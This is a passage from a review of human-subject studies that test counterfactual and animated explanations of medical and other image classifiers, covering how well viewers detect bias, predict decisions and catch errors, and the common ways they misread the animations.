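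The workers may have missed the bias mainly because most of the edited pictures didn't show it. According to a separate gender-recognition network, the apparent gender changed in only 12% of the pictures edited towards a smile and 35% of those edited away from one. The bias was much clearer over the whole set, so someone who inspected only a handful of animations could easily miss it. The gender network labelled 82% of the biased classifier's non-smiling faces as female, compared with 53% for a classifier trained on balanced data.

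StylEx, the method from *Explaining in Style*, makes changes easier to name by showing one at a time. Its generator learns together with the classifier's output and has many internal settings, each of which tends to control one aspect of the picture. The algorithm

1. shifts each setting in many images and measures how much the logit changes,
2. selects the setting with the largest average effect,
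3. sets aside the images in which this setting alone changes the logit considerably, and
4. repeats the search on the remaining images.

Each animation changes one of the selected settings. In one test, people saw two animations of the same attribute and had to pick another example of it from a pair. They succeeded 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 65% to 91% for settings that an older method selected. In another test, people described each change in one to four words. For the most influential attribute of a classifier that judged people's age, everyone used the word "glasses".

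Both tests measure whether people see the same thing in an animation. Neither asked what the participants thought the classifier was doing.

### Preference and a sense of understanding

Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, extended progressive exaggeration to chest X-rays. They added penalties for altering the patient's anatomy or losing objects such as pacemakers, and tested the animations on 12 radiology residents. Each resident looked at six X-rays that a classifier had assessed for an enlarged heart. The residents first saw the classifier's decision without an explanation, then with each of three explanations in random order: a heat map, a loop of two images from a cycle-GAN, and the gradual animation.

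The residents rated how well they understood the decision on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.72 for the animation, 3.31 for the heat map, 3.24 for the cycle-GAN and 3.14 for no explanation. Only the difference between the animation and no explanation was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that the animation was easier to understand than a heat map. Even the significant result is less certain than it looks, because the analysis treats the 72 ratings for each display as independent, although 12 people gave six each, and because the display without an explanation always came first.

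The residents also chose the display they found most helpful for each X-ray. The animation was chosen in 57% of responses according to the text, but in only 24% according to the results table. The table's four shares add up to 63%, though they should total 100% if every response named one display. The animation ranks first in both the text and the table, but the size of its lead is unclear.

The residents' comments are more informative than their ratings, and show that a person can feel they understand a classifier just because they agree with it. In 23 of the 72 responses without an explanation, residents said in effect that they understood the decision because it was correct, or assumed that the system compared the widths of the heart and chest, as they would. Nothing on the screen supported this assumption.

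The animation did give some residents specific information. They complained that the heat map marked parts of the heart but not its border, which they need to measure the heart's width. In the animation, they could see the border move.

The cycle-GAN's images scored higher for realism (4.55 against 4.24) and for looking like the same patient (4.51 against 4.14). This was partly because they were often almost identical to the original X-ray, in which case they explained nothing.

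### Predicting the classifier

Asking people to predict what the classifier will decide is a more demanding test. *GANterfactual* describes a cycle-GAN with an extra penalty for translations that fail to change the classifier's decision. The penalty raised the share of successful translations of chest X-rays from 38% to 95%.

The researchers tested the method on 118 people, only eight of whom had experience in health care. Each person used counterfactual images, LRP heat maps or LIME heat maps to predict whether a classifier would find pneumonia in 12 X-rays. The classifier got half of them wrong. A slider let participants fade the original image into the counterfactual or the heat map.

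People shown counterfactual images predicted the classifier's output more accurately than people shown either type of heat map. The difference was about 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. They were also more satisfied with the explanations.

However, a counterfactual image partly reveals the classifier's decision, because it is supposed to show the opposite. If the lungs become clearer as the slider moves, the decision was probably "pneumonia". People can work this out without knowing how the classifier reaches its decisions. The heat maps lack this clue because they mark similar areas for both decisions.

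The participants' written answers afterwards are better evidence. When asked what the system paid attention to, the counterfactual group was more likely to mention the cloudiness of the lungs, which was the main difference between the two classes in the training data. People who had seen heat maps often named organs or regions instead, such as the abdomen. The researchers could have measured how much each group had learned by asking for predictions on new X-rays shown without explanations.

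The counterfactual group trusted the classifier more than the LRP group did, but not significantly more than the LIME group, even though the LIME group's predictions were much worse. The researchers acknowledge that the LIME group's trust may have been unjustified. The counterfactual group was more confident in its predictions, but only in the correct ones.

### Counterfactual paths against plain examples

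Heat maps are a rather weak comparison if people could learn just as much from ordinary pictures and the classifier's answers. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested this with pictures of two invented block animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which differ in the position of their legs. In the training data, the type of animal was also linked, more weakly, to its colour and shape, but not to its posture or the background.

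Because the researchers generated the pictures, they could change one feature at a time and measure which features the classifier used. Its prediction changed in 42% of pictures when they moved the legs, 7% when they changed the colour and 4% when they changed the shape.

The counterfactual paths are straight lines through the classifier's feature space, much like those of Mirror-CFE. But this classifier is an *invertible network*, which can run backwards to turn any list of features into exactly one picture. So the method needs no separate decoder, which might add changes of its own.

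The study had 240 participants, 192 of whom remained after the researchers removed careless answers and serious misunderstandings. One group saw counterfactual paths, another saw a grid of 50 ordinary pictures sorted by logit, and the last saw pictures with highlighted regions that stood for automatically discovered concepts. Everyone then judged whether each of five features was relevant to the classifier. The table gives the share of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%:

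| Feature | Relevant? | Counterfactual paths | Sorted pictures | Highlighted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Yes | 100% | 86% | 46% |
| Colour | Yes | 82% | 59% | 32% |
| Shape | Yes | 90% | 93% | 32% |
| Background | No | 79% | 96% | 19% |
| Posture | No | 71% | 70% | 32% |
| Average | | 84.5% | 80.8% | 32.2% |

The paths were not significantly better than the sorted pictures overall. They helped people find the legs and the colour, but they also led more people to believe the background mattered. The highlighted concepts did worse than guessing on every feature. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so highlighting a region can't separate them. The same problem should affect any heat map.

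The background changed only slightly along the paths, by 0.045 on the researchers' measure, compared with 0.662 for the legs. Of the 62 people in this group, 21 noticed the change. Twelve of them concluded that the background was relevant, and the other nine decided that such a subtle change couldn't matter.

I think the 12 were less mistaken than their score suggests. Changing the background alone flipped the classifier's prediction in 2.6% of pictures, not far below the 3.9% for shape. Sixt and colleagues reasonably count the background as irrelevant because its effect had no consistent direction, but a viewer can't easily tell this from a few paths.

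How much a feature visibly changes along a path is also a poor guide to its importance. Shape changed more than colour (0.624 against 0.440), but colour influenced the predictions more.

Some mistakes came from how people reasoned. Many expected a relevant feature to fit every picture, so they dismissed colour when they saw both red and blue animals of the same type. Most of them missed the colour bias. People who thought in terms of tendencies handled the exceptions better.

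### Catching wrong predictions

In a hospital, an explanation would be most useful if it helped a doctor notice that the classifier was wrong. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, tested this with short animations of chest X-rays. They use an autoencoder trained independently of the classifier, encode the X-ray as z, and move the code along the gradient of the class score:

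z(λ) = z + λ × ∂F(D(z))/∂z

D is the decoder. The gradient is evaluated only at the starting code, so the path is a straight line in the latent space. Negative values of λ lower the score and gradually remove the apparent sign of disease. The animation mostly moves in this direction because the researchers found that removing a sign made it clearer than exaggerating it.

Two radiologists looked at 240 X-rays in which a classifier had reported one of six findings, wrongly in half the cases. They saw each X-ray once with three heat maps and once with the animation, and rated their confidence in the classifier's prediction from 1 to 5.

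With the animation, their confidence in correct predictions rose by an average of 0.15 points, which was statistically significant. Their confidence in wrong predictions also rose, by 0.04 points, when it should have fallen, though this rise could be due to chance. The animation therefore widened the gap between correct and wrong predictions by only 0.11 points on a five-point scale. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that detecting errors remained difficult and raise possible overconfidence as a concern, but note that some of the reference labels may have been wrong.

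*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), a shorter report on the same experiment, gives more encouraging results for masses. The radiologists' confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for wrong ones. In some X-rays the classifier had mistaken a port, a small implanted device, for a mass. The animation made the port shrink, so the radiologists could see the mistake. Each average comes from only two readers and 40 ratings, so the difference between masses and the other findings may be partly due to chance.

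One of the radiologists also suspected that the classifier recognised a collapsed lung by the chest tube used to treat it. This is a different kind of error, because the prediction can be correct even though the tube is no help in diagnosing a patient who hasn't been treated yet.

The animations are made from a reconstruction of the X-ray, so they don't exactly explain the classifier's prediction on the original. Encoding and decoding an image without any shift lowered the class score by 0.12 on average for images with the disease. A larger latent code produced heat maps that overlapped better with the regions experts had marked, but the animations looked worse, with scattered changes that seemed unrelated to the disease. Choosing the code size by overlap score would therefore have favored the version that people found harder to read.

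### Panels of experts

Lang and colleagues used StylEx to generate hypotheses about classifiers rather than to check single predictions. They trained it for eight tasks on chest X-rays and photographs of the retina and the outer eye. A panel of clinicians, social scientists and engineers then discussed each attribute the algorithm found.

Some of the attributes were known signs of disease, such as an enlarged heart in abnormal X-rays. Others suggested a confounder. For example, thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. It also raised the predicted probability that the person was female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using make-up as a stand-in for sex and age.

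In another result, a pale ring around the cornea lowered the predicted probability of poorly controlled blood sugar, although both tend to become more common with age. The panel noted that the photographs came from a screening programme that referred its sickest patients elsewhere. The older people who remained may therefore have been unusually healthy, which a picture alone would not have shown.

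Explanations of this kind are easy to produce after the fact. In a classifier that predicted race from chest X-rays, the panel expected a higher collarbone to raise the predicted probability that a patient was Black. When it lowered the probability instead, they suggested that the mix of patients in the training data might be the reason. Lang and colleagues present such explanations as hypotheses for further study and state that their method doesn't establish causes.

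For some attributes, the experts could see the change but couldn't clearly describe or explain it. Even a simple change can be hard to describe consistently. For example, the paper attributes predictions of "abnormal" to underexposed X-rays in its abstract but to overexposed ones in its results.

Dermatologists have examined counterfactual images from five medical-image classifiers in a similar way. They found that the classifiers relied partly on pigmentation patterns, which dermatologists also use, and partly on undesirable features such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

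### From understanding to decisions

None of these studies shows that people make better diagnoses with an animation than without one. The closest result is about teaching. *A Generalized Explanation Framework for Visualization of Deep Learning Model Predictions* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2023) reports that counterfactual explanations improved people's performance when they were learning to tell similar classes apart. These explanations highlight the regions that distinguish one class from another, such as a cardinal from a summer tanager, and don't use a path. Learners also need the classifier to be right, whereas a doctor checking a classifier needs to know when it is wrong.

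People who find a flaw in a classifier may not act on it. In pilot studies by Sixt and colleagues, participants judged a classifier fit for use even though they knew it was biased, so the researchers asked about individual features instead.

*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* warns that heat maps can lead people to overestimate a model through confirmation bias, since a viewer who expects the model to use a tumour may take any highlight near it as proof that it does. Sixt and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people often relied on the classifier's predictions instead of the explanations.

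### Common misreadings

Viewers can easily mistake a realistic edit for the reason for the classifier's decision. In the study by Singla and colleagues, 17 responses about the gradual animation mentioned changes in density or other properties unrelated to heart size. The researchers suggest that the classifier may have used these as shortcuts. But 17 responses about the cycle-GAN, which was trained without the classifier, mentioned the same kind of change. The changes may therefore reflect the training images or the way both generators work. One would have to apply each change separately to find out, as with the jay and bulbul earlier.

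In *CheXplaining in Style*, Atad, Dmytrenko and colleagues (2022) had radiologists judge the medical relevance of their counterfactual X-rays. Such judgments don't show whether the classifier uses an edited feature, because a generator can draw a medically relevant change that the classifier ignores. Readers can also mistake an edit for a fact about the disease. *Explaining in Style* cautions that a change in the classifier's output may reflect a bias in its training rather than a real link between the attribute and the label.

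People also tend to name one change when several matter. The StylEx tests encouraged this by asking for the single most prominent attribute. For a cat-and-dog classifier, changing up to ten of the top attributes flipped the decision in only 25% of images, and it took 40 attributes to reach 94%. After a convincing animation of a cat's pupils, a viewer might say that the classifier relies on the pupils, though they are a small part of what separates the two classes.

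None of these studies varied smoothness alone, so they don't show whether a smooth animation seems more trustworthy than a pair of images. Singla and colleagues compared a gradual animation with a loop of two images, but the animation and the loop also used different generators. A program can make a smooth animation from any two pictures by fading one into the other, as the slider in the *GANterfactual* study did. The classifier's score may stay flat for most of the fade and then jump between two frames that look almost identical. A viewer can notice this only if the score appears beside each frame.
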